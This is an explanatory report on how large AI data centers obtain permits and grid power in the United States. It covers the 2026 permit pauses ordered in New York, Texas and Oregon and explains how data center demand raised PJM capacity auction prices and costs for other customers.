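# State pauses on large data center permits and who pays for the grid: AI's need for power as a governance lever

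## How does an AI data center get its power and its permits?

An AI data center is a building or group of buildings that houses the computers on which companies train and run artificial intelligence models. The largest use as much electricity as a city. In the United States, each one needs permits from local and state governments, and most buy power from a grid they share with homes and other businesses. In the summer of 2026, the governors of New York and Texas ordered pauses on new data center projects (Lawson, Parfomak and Offutt, *Data Centers and the Electricity Grid*, 2026). During the same months, federal and state regulators argued about who should pay for the power plants and lines needed to meet the new demand. Because companies cannot train or run the most capable AI models without these sites, whoever controls the permits or the power may also have some control over AI.

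### Units and sizes

Power is the rate at which a site uses electricity. A megawatt (MW) is a million watts, and a gigawatt (GW) is 1,000 MW. A site that draws 1 MW for one hour uses one megawatt-hour of energy, which is 1,000 of the kilowatt-hours (kWh) on a household bill. *Clouds, Cables, and Megawatts* (Scott, 2026) converts these units into homes, using the federal figure of 10,791 kWh a year for an average household. A data center that draws 100 MW all year uses about as much electricity as 81,000 homes. By the same arithmetic, 500 MW would supply about 406,000 homes, and 1 GW about 812,000.

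The biggest AI sites have now reached a gigawatt. The research group Epoch AI, in *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026), ranks the Anthropic-Amazon campus at New Carlisle, Indiana, first in November 2026 with about 1,037 MW, followed by Colossus 2 with 946 MW and OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, with 824 MW. For comparison, the city of San Diego draws about 800 MW on average. The data center figures cover only the computing hardware. Cooling and other equipment add a fifth or more, which would bring New Carlisle to roughly 1,240 MW at its peak. The figures are also estimates, based partly on satellite images of cooling equipment, and Epoch AI expects about four in five to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. Microsoft's Fairwater campus in Wisconsin should pass 2,200 MW in 2028.

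Ordinary data centers are far smaller. Scott cites an industry average of 40 MW for 2025. According to a Department of Energy study that Lawson and colleagues summarize, all data centers together used about 4.7% of the country's electricity in 2024 and are projected to use between 9.5% and 15.3% in 2030.

### The approvals for a 500 MW project

A developer who wants to build a 500 MW data center needs approval from several bodies, each of which decides its own part. The Utah Legislature's *Overview of state and local approvals in Utah* (2026) lists a local land authority, building and fire officials, several state environmental divisions, a utility and sometimes the state's utility commission. Other states divide approvals similarly. Many of the reviews run at the same time, so the slowest one largely determines when the data center can open.

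The developer usually starts with the city or county, which controls land use. If the zoning already allows a data center, local staff check the plans against existing standards, generally without a public hearing. If the land needs rezoning, which is likely for a large site on farmland, the planning commission holds a hearing and local elected officials can vote no. Many local governments have banned or restricted data centers in advance. The Georgetown Climate Center's *What to Make of Data Center Moratoriums?* cites a count by the news site Heatmap of more than 530 such local laws. Firm figures for how long zoning takes are hard to find. Developers and others who spoke to ITPro for *The biggest hurdles for data center construction* said permitting in general takes months rather than days or weeks.

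The developer next needs environmental permits from the state. A data center needs an air permit mainly because of its backup generators, which are usually diesel engines. The federal Clean Air Act requires the developer to get this permit, called a New Source Review permit, before construction, and a state or local agency usually issues it. Utah requires one once a site could emit 5 tons a year of a common pollutant. The public has at least 30 days to comment on the draft permit. Some developers must first measure the air at the site, which adds about a year, and opponents can contest the result. The state agency can refuse a project that does not meet the standards.

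Backup engines that rarely run usually count as a minor source of pollution. A developer who builds a gas power plant on site to avoid waiting for the grid faces much heavier review and may have to buy scarce emissions offsets. Stanford Law School's *Getting to Yes* warns developers that air permitting often takes longer than local approval, so buying land first can be a costly mistake.

The water permits a data center needs depend on its design. A site that takes water from an existing supplier and sends its waste to an existing sewer may need little from the state beyond a filing about stormwater during construction. A site that drills its own wells or discharges into a river needs individual approval, which the state can refuse. In Utah, neighbors have 20 days to protest an application for water rights and at least 30 days to comment on a discharge permit.

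The electrical connection generally takes longest. A developer can buy power from the local utility, contract with a particular power plant that delivers over the grid, or build a plant that feeds the site directly. Most choose the utility. Lawson and colleagues cite an industry database in which only a quarter of planned data center capacity would rely on power generated on site, with about 2 GW of that running by mid-2026.

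Before connecting a customer of this size, the utility or the owner of the high-voltage lines carries out an interconnection study. The grid has power to spare for most hours of the year, so engineers focus on the few hours when it does not, typically the hottest summer afternoons and the coldest winter nights. They check whether another 500 MW would overload a line or leave the region short of generation. If it would, the customer waits until someone builds the missing capacity. State law gives a utility a monopoly in its territory and in return requires it to serve everyone there, so it tends to offer a large customer a connection date and a price instead of refusing.

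Dominion Energy, the utility for much of northern Virginia, serves the largest data center market in the world. Blackwell (2026), who directs Dominion's data center business, described the steps for connecting a data center in a letter to the regional grid operator. The developer secures the land, submits an engineered site plan and pays a $250,000 deposit. Dominion then spends 9 to 12 months on an engineering study that lists the equipment required, its likely cost and an estimated date for power. The developer has 90 days to request a construction agreement and another 90 to sign it. Signing reserves capacity on the grid and makes the developer liable for Dominion's spending if the project does not go ahead. Power typically arrives three years after Dominion orders the equipment.

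That adds up to about four years if nothing goes wrong. In 2024 Dominion said three to four years was typical but new large connections could take as long as seven, Axios (2024) reported. A 500 MW project might also have to apply in two parts, because Dominion's queue has a cap of 300 MW per project, according to News From The States.

A developer can withdraw until it signs the construction agreement, and many do. By July 2025 Dominion had signed some kind of contract for 47 GW of data center capacity, but 30.1 GW of this had only reached the engineering study. Dominion's own forecast for data center demand in 2046 is 16.6 GW. Data centers also tend to draw less power than they contract for. Announced totals of planned capacity are likely to overstate future demand in the same way.

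In some states a utility commission must also approve the supply contract. Utah's commission reviews certain contracts for projects that expect to reach 100 MW within five years, and can reject them.

Tax incentives are the only item on the list that the developer could do without. Scott cites a count of 36 states with subsidies specifically for data centers, 11 of which disclose the recipients. Most of the subsidies are sales tax exemptions on equipment, and Virginia's cost the state almost $1 billion, according to a 2023 legislative study. Kansas offers its exemption to projects that invest at least $250 million and create 20 jobs within two years. A legislature can withdraw these incentives without forbidding construction, though the developer may then go to a neighboring state. Some states have begun to cut back. Iowa now limits its exemption for new sites to 10 or 15 years, and Florida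 raised the minimum size to qualify from 15 MW to 100 MW, according to the Center on Global Energy Policy's *Data Centers and Their Energy Use*.

### Who regulates what

The Federal Power Act divides authority over electricity between the federal government and the states. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) regulates wholesale sales from generators to utilities and transmission across state lines. States regulate retail sales to the final customer, local distribution, and the siting of power plants and most transmission lines. A data center consumes the power it buys, so it counts as a retail customer regardless of its size. The law firm Pillsbury notes that steel mills and refineries have always had the same status.

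Federal agencies therefore issue few of the permits described above. The Congressional Research Service's *Data Center Energy Infrastructure* (2025) lists the main exceptions, including nuclear plants, hydroelectric dams, interstate gas pipelines and anything on federal land. President Trump ordered agencies in July 2025 to speed up data center permitting, but the order does not apply to county zoning decisions.

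In much of the country, a regional grid operator sits between the generators and the utilities. It directs the flow of power over lines that other companies own and runs the wholesale markets. The largest, PJM, covers more than 65 million people in all or part of 13 states and Washington, D.C., including northern Virginia. FERC must approve PJM's rules. The Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT) runs a grid that carries about 90% of the state's demand and is largely separate from its neighbors. FERC's authority rests on interstate commerce, so it does not extend to ERCOT's market. The Southeast and much of the West have no regional operator, and many utilities there still own both the power plants and the lines.

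Large data centers strain this division because a 500 MW retail customer affects the wholesale system in several states. In 2025 FERC rejected a special tariff that Tri-State, a wholesale power supplier, had drafted for very large users. The tariff included minimum purchase requirements for retail customers, and JD Supra's *Federal–State Jurisdictional Issues Raised by Data Centers and Large Load Interconnections* attributes the rejection to the rule that only states may regulate retail service. In June 2026 FERC ordered PJM and five other grid operators to justify or change their rules for connecting large loads (customers with very high demand). According to the Washington Examiner's *Regulators order transmission rules overhaul to support data center boom*, FERC had never before asserted authority over retail connections.

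The limits of that authority are still unsettled. In October FERC rejected most of a PJM plan to sometimes cut power to large loads that had not brought matching new generation. It found that the plan intruded on state jurisdiction and might be discriminatory, as Howland (2026) reported in *FERC rejects most of PJM's large load interconnection plan*.

PJM filed a new proposal in November. According to Holland & Knight's *RTOs/ISOs Answer FERC's Large-Load Orders* (2026), PJM would study large loads and new power plants together in a 12-month process, and would connect some customers sooner if they could cut their demand within five minutes of an instruction. If FERC agrees, PJM expects to take the first requests in late November 2027, according to The Vanguard USA's *PJM Files Fast Energization Plan for Large Loads at FERC*. A faster study would shorten only part of the wait, because the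 lines and plants found to be needed would still take years to build.

### Three costs on a shared grid

Once connected, the 500 MW data center can raise the cost of the grid in three ways. First, it needs lines and substations. Some of these are at the site, but the data center's demand can also overload lines many miles away. The Congressional Research Service reports that a 67-mile high-voltage line in Maryland is under development partly because data centers in the region grew more than PJM expected.

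The data center also needs capacity, which is a commitment by a power plant to be available when demand peaks. PJM buys capacity at an auction, separately from electricity. Because the data center runs day and night, it can add nearly its full 500 MW to peak demand unless it agrees to cut back.

The third cost is the energy itself, about 4.4 million megawatt-hours a year at full use. Grid operators generally use the cheapest available plants first, so extra demand requires more expensive ones and raises the wholesale price for every buyer at that hour.

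By default, everyone on the grid shares these costs. A data center that buys from the utility gets its power from the same plants and lines as nearby houses, and nobody can trace a unit of electricity to a particular customer. Regulators add up what the utility spends and set rates that recover the total across all the electricity it sells.

In a simplified example, a utility spends $2 billion a year and sells 20 billion kWh at a uniform 10 cents per kWh. The data center buys another 4.38 billion kWh. If serving it costs an extra $600 million a year, the uniform rate rises to about 10.7 cents. The data center pays $467 million of that extra cost, and the other customers pay the remaining $133 million, or about $72 a year for an average household. If serving it costs only $300 million, the rate falls to about 9.4 cents and the same household saves about $61 a year. Other customers' bills rise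 when the data center costs more per kWh to serve than the existing average, and fall when it costs less. Real utilities charge different rates to different classes of customer, which reduces the effect but doesn't eliminate it.

Data center growth can lower or raise electricity prices. Lawson and colleagues review research from Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, which found that prices generally fell from 2019 through 2025 in the states where data center demand grew most. One likely reason is that utilities there spread the cost of existing equipment over more sales. This offers little reassurance to a region that has run out of spare plants, where each new customer requires new construction. Lawson and colleagues count data centers among the causes of PJM's price increases in 2025 and 2026.

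States and regulators can interrupt this process at two points, by withholding a permit or by changing who pays for the grid. Refusing a permit may reduce the amount of AI computing or just move it, depending on where else developers can find land and power. Whether households pay depends on rules that FERC, PJM and the state commissions are still rewriting. Any of these measures may be temporary, because a pause can expire and a court or the federal government may be able to overturn it.

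## Which states have paused permits, and what does each pause stop?

The governors of New York, Texas and Oregon paused some approvals for data centers in 2026, each by order or letter rather than a new law. New York and Oregon are withholding environmental permits, while Texas is withholding permission for large data centers to draw power from the grid. None of these measures stops all construction, because a project can go ahead if it already has the paused approval or never needed it. The New York Legislature also passed a stricter pause, which the governor had neither signed nor vetoed by late November.

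### New York

New York's legislature acted before the governor did, passing the Responsible Data Center Development Act on June 4. The act would bar new state permits for one year for data centers with a peak demand of 20 MW or more. Much of the act would outlast the pause, including separate electricity and water rates for large data centers, a public hearing in the host community before any future permit, required local investment, and wage standards for construction workers (New York State Senate, *NY State Senator Kristen Gonzalez Passes Data Center Moratorium*, 2026).

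In May, Governor Kathy Hochul ruled out a "flat-out moratorium" because she did not want New York to be inhospitable to a growing industry, according to WXXI News' *Gov. Hochul once resisted a data center pause* (2026). Two months later she imposed a pause. She said the state had 30 pending applications and that the scale of the projects had helped convince her.

Hochul signed Executive Order 62 on July 14, effective immediately. It covers data centers that consume, or can consume, at least 50 MW. For both new sites and expansions, the state's Department of Environmental Conservation (DEC) must hold applications for discretionary permits, which officials can refuse after judging the project, without deciding them. DEC still grants ministerial permits, which go to anyone who meets fixed requirements. These include simple registrations and coverage under the state's existing general permits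 for water discharges, according to the law firm Davis Polk's *New York State enacts data center moratorium* (2026).

The order is fairly hard to evade. Buildings on the same or adjoining sites count as one data center, so a developer cannot avoid the pause by splitting a 100 MW campus into four 25 MW buildings. DEC can also require applicants to state in writing whether an application relates to a data center. Kosek and Lee (2026), in *New York Imposes One-Year Moratorium On Data Center Construction*, argue that this power extends the order's reach considerably, because the pause can apply even if the developer has not identified the project as a data center.

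The difference between the two thresholds matters more for ordinary data centers than for frontier AI. The industry average of 40 MW falls between them, so the act would stop an average new data center that the order allows. The big AI projects are far above both thresholds. When the act passed, the Senate counted 28 large data centers waiting to connect to New York's grid, with a combined demand of 9,682 MW, or about 346 MW each on average.

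The order exempts facilities above 50 MW that are used mainly for manufacturing, research, education or medical care. A university could therefore build a 60 MW computing center for research, but a company that wanted to use the same building to run a chatbot would have to wait. Applications that DEC had found complete before July 14 can also proceed. The order does not mention renewals of existing permits for projects under construction. Kosek and Lee take this to mean that renewals are unaffected, but they advise builders to check with DEC.

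Towns can also still rezone land, approve site plans and issue building permits for projects that cannot yet get their state permits. The law firm Hodgson Russ warns in *Governor Hochul Signs First Statewide Data Center Moratorium in the U.S* that these approvals may be hard to get in practice, because nobody knows what the state will require after the pause.

Suppose the developer of a 500 MW data center applied in June for an air permit for its backup generators. The project has to wait if DEC had not yet found the application complete on July 14, but the review continues as normal if DEC had found it complete by July 13. A developer whose generators needed only a registration would also avoid the pause, though a site with hundreds of megawatts of diesel engines would have difficulty qualifying for one.

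The pause ends when the state's Department of Public Service, which oversees utilities, submits its findings and a final study of the environmental effects of data centers. The department has 12 months to do this, so officials expect the pause to last about a year. But Kosek and Lee point out that the order sets no end date, so the pause continues if the study is late. The act's pause would have a fixed length of one year.

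As of November 23, Hochul had neither signed nor vetoed the act and had until the end of the year to decide, according to WXXI News' *Gov. Hochul vetoes bill that would have required AI accuracy warnings* (2026). Hodgson Russ expected her to veto it because she had already issued her own order. The trade group Tech:NYC, whose members include Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI, prefers the governor's approach. If she signs the act, new data centers between 20 and 50 MW will lose their exemption.

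### Texas

Texas has had two pauses, one on grid connections and one on environmental permits. National Law Review's *Texas Large Loads* explains that environmental permits had resumed by November, but there was no public sign that grid approvals had. News reports that month that the state had lifted its freeze were therefore only partly right.

The grid pause began on August 3, when Governor Greg Abbott told the Public Utility Commission of Texas and ERCOT, the state's main grid operator, to audit every data center seeking a connection before approving any more. Customers had asked ERCOT for about 474 GW of new connections, more than five times the grid's record demand, and roughly 90% of this was for data centers. Each project must disclose its owners, its tax breaks, how much of its own power and water it will supply, and how it will limit noise and other effects on its neighbors, according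 to the Office of the Texas Governor's *Governor Abbott Directs Comprehensive Data Center Audit* (2026). ERCOT must refuse to connect any project that breaks the rules.

ERCOT responded the same day by halting approvals for data centers and cryptocurrency mines of 75 MW or more at energization, the step at which a site can start to draw power. It also delayed Batch Zero, its first study of large loads as a group. The study sorts customers of 75 MW or more into those already studied enough to connect, those that need more study now, and those that must wait for a later round. ERCOT had planned to announce the results on August 7, but its notice *Update Regarding Batch Zero Timelines and Processes* (2026) shows that it withheld them for every large load. So a steel mill in the batch would also have had to wait for its classification, even though the halt on energization did not apply to it.

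That part of the delay was short. On August 20 the commission allowed ERCOT to continue Batch Zero on a modified schedule. In September ERCOT issued conditional classifications that put 204 projects (66.4 GW of demand) in the group closest to connection, put 158 (127.9 GW) in the group needing study, and excluded another 373 (302.2 GW) from the batch. These figures suggest that much of the planned capacity in the Texas queue would not have been close to approval even without a pause.

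Lawyers disagreed about whether to call the August measure a pause. Pillsbury (2026) concluded that Texas had adopted a stricter test of which projects were ready rather than halting development. Gibson Dunn's *What Governor Abbott's Data Center Audit Directive Means for ERCOT* (2026) likewise said the directive was not a moratorium. Sid Miller, the state's agriculture commissioner, called the directive "all hat and no cattle" and wanted tougher action, The Texas Tribune reported.

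The effect depends on how far along a project is. A developer three years from opening can keep planning and answering ERCOT's questions. But Walton (2026), in *ERCOT aims to complete Texas governor's data center audit by December*, reported that 17 large loads, with about 6.6 GW of demand, had passed every ERCOT check except approval to energize. The measure blocks that final approval for the data centers among them, so they can't proceed.

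Data centers below 75 MW could still start drawing grid power during the August pause, although ERCOT said it would send questions to those above 25 MW. The pause did not affect sites in the parts of Texas outside ERCOT's grid or sites that planned to run entirely on their own power plants. Excluding self-powered sites gave developers a reason to build gas generation on site and avoid the grid.

Abbott closed the last of these routes on September 21 by ordering the Texas Commission on Environmental Quality (TCEQ) to issue no permits related to data center projects until ERCOT had completed its review. According to the law firm Bracewell in *Governor Abbott Orders TCEQ to Pause All Permit Issuance* (National Law Review, 2026), the order had no size threshold and applied whether or not a project wanted a grid connection. It could also stop a separate company from getting an air permit for a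 gas plant that would mainly supply a data center. Sites that already had their environmental permits could still be built, so Bracewell slightly overstates the order's effect in saying that it effectively paused all data center development in the state until mid-December.

Bracewell also noticed that the order was unclear about standard permits. A developer who registers for one can start construction within 45 days unless TCEQ objects, so the agency may never make a decision that it could pause. This soon became a practical problem. *Texas Continued Permitting Data Centers After Abbott's Pause, Report Finds* (Baddour, 2026) says that FracTracker and Public Citizen, two groups critical of the industry, identified 35 permitting actions in the weeks after Abbott's order. TCEQ then suspended permits it had cleared and shut down its automated filing system so that staff would have to review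 applications on paper, according to *Texas regulators are resuming environmental permits for data centers*, a Texas Tribune story reprinted by La Nación.

The environmental pause lasted less than eight weeks. On November 13 Abbott's office told TCEQ that ERCOT had finished gathering information about effects on communities, and by November 16 the agency was issuing permits again. ERCOT had not finished the audit, but it had received replies from 93% of 465 projects and planned to report its findings on December 10. Public Citizen objected that TCEQ had restarted without publishing the results or explaining how it would use them. SpaceX was one of the first to benefit, receiving an air permit for a planned $24 billion data center at Starbase, according to FOX 7 Austin's *Texas data center permits moving forward again following Abbott pause*.

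The halt on energization appears to continue, as National Law Review found no notice or order lifting it as of November 28. Abbott's letter set no end date, and Jones Day's *Texas Pauses Data Center Approvals for Statewide Audit, Stops Short of Ban* (2026) noted that the letter left unclear whether a project could proceed after passing its own audit or had to wait for all the other audits. The utility commission will discuss ERCOT's findings on December 17. Abbott lost reelection in November, and his successor, Gina Hinojosa, has promised a new pause.

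A 500 MW data center in Texas can therefore get its environmental permits again but cannot yet draw power from ERCOT. A data center of the same size with its own gas plant faced no pause in August, could not get new permits from late September to mid-November, and can now proceed. The same was true of a 60 MW data center on the grid, which is too small for the halt on energization to apply.

A smaller restriction does not depend on the audit. On September 14, Abbott told the Texas Water Development Board to enforce its annual survey of water use. The penalties apply only to data centers that fail to return the survey, which commit a criminal offense and cannot get certain state water permits.

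### Oregon

On September 8, Oregon Governor Tina Kotek directed all state agencies to pause unapproved requests to use state-owned land for data center projects. The pause covers transactions including sales, leases, land-use permits, easements and rights-of-way (Porter, 2026, *Gov. Kotek pauses data center projects on state land until 2027*). It runs through July 1, 2027, unless the governor's office or the legislature changes it.

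This pause mostly did not affect developers building on private land. The main exception was a project that needed an easement to cross state property, for example with a power line or a water pipe.

Kotek's second directive also covered private land. On October 9 she told the Oregon Department of Environmental Quality to issue no air or water permits before July 2027 for new data centers or expansions of existing ones. OPB's *Gov. Kotek expands Oregon data center moratorium* (2026) reported that most large data centers could not be built without these permits. The pause would stop the 500 MW project anywhere in Oregon, because its backup generators alone would require a permit.

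Kotek also told the department to stop processing requests from cities and counties to renew or change their own wastewater permits to accommodate data centers. This closes a route that New York left open, in which a data center sends its waste to a city sewer. The data center may not need its own discharge permit, but the city may need to change its permit to take the extra water.

Kotek's directive runs until a set date, which does not depend on a study or an audit. She chose the date to give herself time to consider an advisory committee's recommendations and the legislature time to act in its 2027 session. Developers therefore have a firmer idea of when permits might resume than they do in New York, although she could change the date.

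The pause will probably most affect companies that want to expand existing sites. Amazon has more than a dozen very large data centers in Morrow and Umatilla counties, in eastern Oregon. These can keep running, since the directive covers only new and expanding data centers, but a new building with its own generators would have to wait until July. An Amazon executive complained that Kotek had acted abruptly and without consulting the people affected, and said Oregon could lose thousands of jobs and billions of dollars of investment as a result.

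### States that stopped short of a pause

Maine could have been the first state to pause permits. Its legislature passed a bill in April 2026, three months before New York's order, but the governor vetoed it that month, so it blocked no permits. The New York act will also have no effect unless Hochul signs it, which is one reason executive orders have mattered more than legislation so far.

Pennsylvania's order of August 18 sets conditions for data centers but does not halt any permits. The conditions can make a project more expensive or change its design, but a 500 MW project can proceed as soon as it meets them. In Oregon, a developer who agreed to every demand would still have to wait until July.

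Other states may follow. At least 15 states besides New York were considering a ban or pause in late October, according to figures from the National Conference of State Legislatures that WXXI News cited.

### City and county pauses

Local governments have acted more often than the states. Heatmap counts more than 530 local laws, but that total includes outright bans and other restrictions, so there are presumably fewer temporary pauses. Local pauses usually apply to zoning and site plans, which the state orders don't affect. A project that avoids one kind of pause can therefore still be subject to the other.

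In June, the board of East Fishkill, a town north of New York City, adopted a three-year pause after residents objected to a proposed 1 GW data center that could have been the largest in the state, according to WAMC's *Gov. Hochul, with AOC and Pat Ryan, says not a 'single tax* (2026). Hochul's order would probably have stopped the project too. But the town's pause runs until June 2029, about two years after the state expects to finish its study, so the end of the state pause would not by itself let the project proceed.

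San Marcos adopted Texas's first city pause in June, The Texas Tribune reported, two months before Abbott's letter. TCEQ began issuing permits again in November, but that did not change any city's rules.

A local pause applies only within the town's borders, so a developer may only have to move a few miles. Moving becomes harder as more towns adopt pauses. In a September poll by Siena University, 63% of New York voters said they would not want a data center near their part of the state after Hochul's pause ends, which suggests that many more towns could face pressure to refuse data centers.

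### The state measures compared

| Measure | Legal instrument | Size threshold | What it stops | What it leaves alone | End date or condition | Latest status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York, June 4 | Bill passed by the legislature | 20 MW | New state permits | Smaller data centers | One year after taking effect | Neither signed nor vetoed on November 23 |
| New York, July 14 | Executive order | 50 MW | Discretionary state environmental permits | Applications already complete; local and ministerial permits; research, education, medical and manufacturing sites | Final state study and findings, due by July 2027 | In force |
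| Texas, August 3 | Governor's letter to the utility commission and ERCOT | 75 MW for energization | Approval to draw power from ERCOT's grid | Self-powered sites; areas outside ERCOT | Completion of the audit; no fixed date | No public sign of an end on November 28 |
| Texas, September 21 | Governor's letter to TCEQ | None | State environmental permits, including those for power plants serving data centers | Permits already issued | Completion of ERCOT's review | Ended November 13 |
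| Oregon, September 8 | Governor's directive to state agencies | None stated | Sales, leases, easements and other uses of state land | Private land; requests already approved | July 1, 2027 | In force |
| Oregon, October 9 | Governor's letter to the environmental agency | None stated | Air and water permits; changes to municipal wastewater permits for data centers | Existing sites that are not expanding | July 1, 2027 | In force |
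| Maine, April | Bill passed by the legislature | Not applicable | Nothing | All projects | Not applicable | Vetoed in April |
| Pennsylvania, August 18 | Order setting conditions | Not applicable | Nothing | Projects that meet the conditions | Not applicable | Not a pause |

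## How do data centers raise the price of capacity for everyone?

None of the three states that paused permits belongs to PJM, where the main dispute is over cost. The price of capacity there rose about elevenfold between the 2024/25 and 2028/29 delivery years, in large part because of data centers. Because buyers across the region usually pay the same auction price, a household in Ohio can pay more when a developer plans a data center in Virginia.

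### How the auction works

PJM buys most of its capacity through auctions, each covering one delivery year from June to May. Each winning plant earns a fixed payment per megawatt for every day of that year, and in return has to be ready to run when PJM needs it. PJM normally holds the auction about three years ahead, which gives companies some time to build new plants, but recent auctions have come later. According to PJM's *2028/2029 Base Residual Auction Report* (2026), the July 2026 auction took place about 23 months before the delivery year begins.

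PJM starts with a load forecast, its estimate of the highest demand it will face that year. It adds the demand that local utilities expect from large new customers, and most of that new demand now comes from data centers.

Next, PJM sets a reserve target. It wants demand to exceed supply on no more than one day in ten years, and for 2028/29 it calculated that this would take 20% more installed capacity than peak demand. A data center that draws 500 MW at the peak therefore requires 600 MW of installed power plants. Because plants sometimes break down or run short of fuel, PJM credits each one with only part of its full output, and it counts those 600 MW as about 470 MW of accredited capacity. Auction prices and quantities are in accredited megawatts. The requirement for the whole region was 156,013 MW of accredited capacity.

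PJM draws a demand curve for the auction in place of bids from households and businesses. The curve sets the most PJM will pay for each quantity of capacity. This price is high when the region is short of its target and falls as reserves grow, because one more plant is worth less when there are already plenty.

Plant owners then submit offers, each with an amount and a minimum price. Most existing plants have to take part. In July the region failed PJM's test for market power, so PJM also capped the offer prices of existing plants. PJM accepts the cheapest offers first and works upward until supply meets the demand curve. Every accepted plant receives the price at that point, even if its owner offered a much lower one. If power lines cannot carry enough electricity into one area, the price there can be higher than in the rest of the region.

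PJM bills the cost of capacity to the utilities and retailers that buy power for end customers (load-serving entities), roughly in proportion to their customers' share of peak demand. These companies recover the cost through retail rates and contracts. State regulators influence how utilities divide their cost between households and businesses.

### A small example

Suppose plant owners offer 100 MW at $50 per MW-day, 20 MW at $150 and 10 MW at $325. Customers need 110 MW. PJM accepts all of the cheapest offer and half of the next one, so the price is $150 and customers pay $16,500 a day.

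Now suppliers must also serve data centers that need 15 MW. Total demand is 125 MW, so PJM has to accept some of the most expensive offer, and the price for everyone rises to $325. The data centers pay $4,875 a day. The older customers still use 110 MW, but their bill more than doubles to $35,750.

The owners of the extra 15 MW asked for only $3,125 a day, but the combined bill rose by $24,125 because the higher price also applied to the 110 MW that had already cleared at $150. A regulated utility that averages its costs would have spread only the $3,125 across its customers. The auction instead raises the price of every megawatt, so a fairly small increase in demand can be very expensive for existing customers.

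Most of the extra money goes to the owners of existing plants. Talen Energy (2026), a power company, sold 10,180 MW in the July auction and expects to earn about $1,208 million from it. At the 2024/25 price, it would have earned about $107 million for the same capacity.

If the data centers in the example needed 25 MW, total demand would be 135 MW, but owners would have offered only 130 MW. PJM would buy all of it and still be 5 MW short. With no more offers to accept, the demand curve or a price cap would set the price. The last two PJM auctions ended roughly this way.

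### Prices, the cap and the shortfall

The figures below come from PJM's auction report and PJM (2025), its announcement of the previous auction's results. The last column comes from PJM's simulations of each auction without a cap.

| Delivery year | Price per MW-day | Capacity bought times price | Shortfall across the region | Simulated price without the cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024/25 | $28.92 | $2.2 billion | None | No cap of this kind |
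| 2025/26 | $269.92 | $14.7 billion | None | No cap of this kind |
| 2026/27 | $329.17 | $16.1 billion | None | $388.57 |
| 2027/28 | $333.44 | $16.4 billion | About 6,500 MW | $529.80 |
| 2028/29 | $325.00 | $16.4 billion | 6,831 MW | $554.72 |

In its latest auction, PJM bought 138,318 MW of capacity at $325 per MW per day, which comes to $16.41 billion over 365 days.

The price has reached the cap in all three auctions that had one. The cap resulted from an agreement between PJM and Pennsylvania's governor, Josh Shapiro, according to Utility Dive. It originally covered two auctions. The White House and the governors of all 13 PJM states then supported extending it to two more, according to PJM's *Board Decision on Price Collar for 2028/2029 and 2029/2030 Capacity Auctions* (2026). There is also a price floor, which was $175 in July.

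The price fell slightly from 2027/28 to 2028/29 because the price cap fell, so the drop is not evidence that supply improved. PJM sets the cap at $256.75 per megawatt of installed capacity, then uses a benchmark plant to convert it to a price per accredited megawatt. PJM gave that plant a little more credit for 2028/29, which lowered the converted cap to $325.

Even at the cap, PJM could not buy enough capacity to meet its reserve target of 20%, and ended up with 14.7%. According to PJM (2026), these two auctions were the first in its history in which the whole region fell short. PJM will have less to fall back on if a heat wave coincides with several plant failures, though the shortfall doesn't make blackouts certain, or even likely on a given day.

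PJM estimates that without the cap, the July auction would have cost $29.7 billion, which is $13.3 billion more than it did. The price would have been $776.69 in the area around Chicago and $554.72 elsewhere. But PJM would have bought only 77 MW more capacity, so in the short term the cap saved customers a lot of money and barely reduced supply. The simulation assumes that owners would have made the same offers without a cap, which PJM says it cannot know. PJM also warns that a cap can discourage investment. That effect would appear over several years as companies decide whether to build, so rerunning a single auction cannot measure it.

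### Rerunning the auctions without data centers

Monitoring Analytics, PJM's independent market monitor, estimates how much data centers add to the cost of capacity. It keeps the offers that plant owners actually made, removes data center demand from the load forecast, and recalculates the price and quantity. It attributes the difference in total cost to data centers.

Monitoring Analytics' *Market Monitor Report* (2026) put this at $6.3 billion, or 38.2% of the total, for the July 2026 auction and $29.4 billion, or 46.2%, for the last four auctions together. The company's annual market report, Monitoring Analytics (2026), gives separate figures for the two middle auctions. Subtracting those and the July 2026 figure from the four-auction sum gives the figure for 2025/26.

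| Delivery year | Existing data centers in the forecast | Expected additions | Cost attributed to all data centers | Share of auction cost | Cost without data centers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025/26 | 3,273 MW | 4,654 MW | $9.3 billion | 63% | $5.4 billion |
| 2026/27 | 4,101 MW | 7,892 MW | $7.3 billion | 45% | $8.9 billion |
| 2027/28 | 4,053 MW | 13,018 MW | $6.5 billion | 40% | $9.9 billion |
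| 2028/29 | 5,034 MW | 16,436 MW | $6.3 billion | 38% | $10.1 billion |

The amount attributed to data centers fell by about a third while their forecast demand almost tripled. This is partly because the cap held the actual cost near $16 billion, so further data center demand added to the shortage instead of the price. If the monitor had compared its result for July with PJM's uncapped estimate of $29.7 billion, the data centers' share would have been far larger.

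The last column shows that the cost without any data centers nearly doubled over the four auctions. In the latest auction it was more than four times the $2.2 billion of 2024/25, though that comparison is rough because Dominion's territory was outside the auction in 2024/25. Data centers therefore cannot have caused all of the increase in price, and Monitoring Analytics agrees.

Most of the data center demand in these forecasts did not exist when PJM made them. For 2028/29, expected additions made up 77% of that demand. In the 2027/28 auction, about $6.2 billion of the $6.5 billion in customer costs attributed to data centers was for sites not yet built, Utility Dive reported, citing the monitor's analysis.

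That split should not be taken too literally, because the effects of the two groups overlap. In the small example, suppose 5 MW of the 15 MW of data centers already exist and the other 10 MW are planned. Demand would be 115 MW without the planned data centers and 120 MW without the existing ones, and in both cases the price would fall back to $150. Removing either group alone would eliminate the whole price increase, so calculating each group's share this way gives a total of 200%.

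The method also holds the offers fixed. That is reasonable for estimating the effect on one auction, since owners cannot build or replace a plant in a few weeks, but it is less reliable over four years. If data centers had never come to PJM, prices would have been lower and some owners might have closed plants they kept open. The cost without data centers would then have been higher than the monitor calculates.

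### Other reasons for the increase

Plant closures reduced supply before most of the data center growth arrived. The generating capacity inside PJM's region, measured at full output, fell from 198,727 MW for 2021/22 to 186,134 MW for 2025/26. That 12.6 GW loss was larger than the total data center demand in the 2025/26 forecast, 7.9 GW. Capacity has since partly recovered, to 193,379 MW for 2028/29, but closures continue. Owners offered 3,541 MW less coal capacity in the July auction than in the previous one, mainly because they plan to close plants.

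High prices have so far attracted little new supply. New plants and upgrades to existing ones supplied 525 MW in the July auction, less than 0.4% of what PJM bought and down from 774 MW in the previous auction. PJM's total purchases still rose by more than 3,700 MW, mostly because it credited existing plants with more capacity and fewer owners stayed out of the auction.

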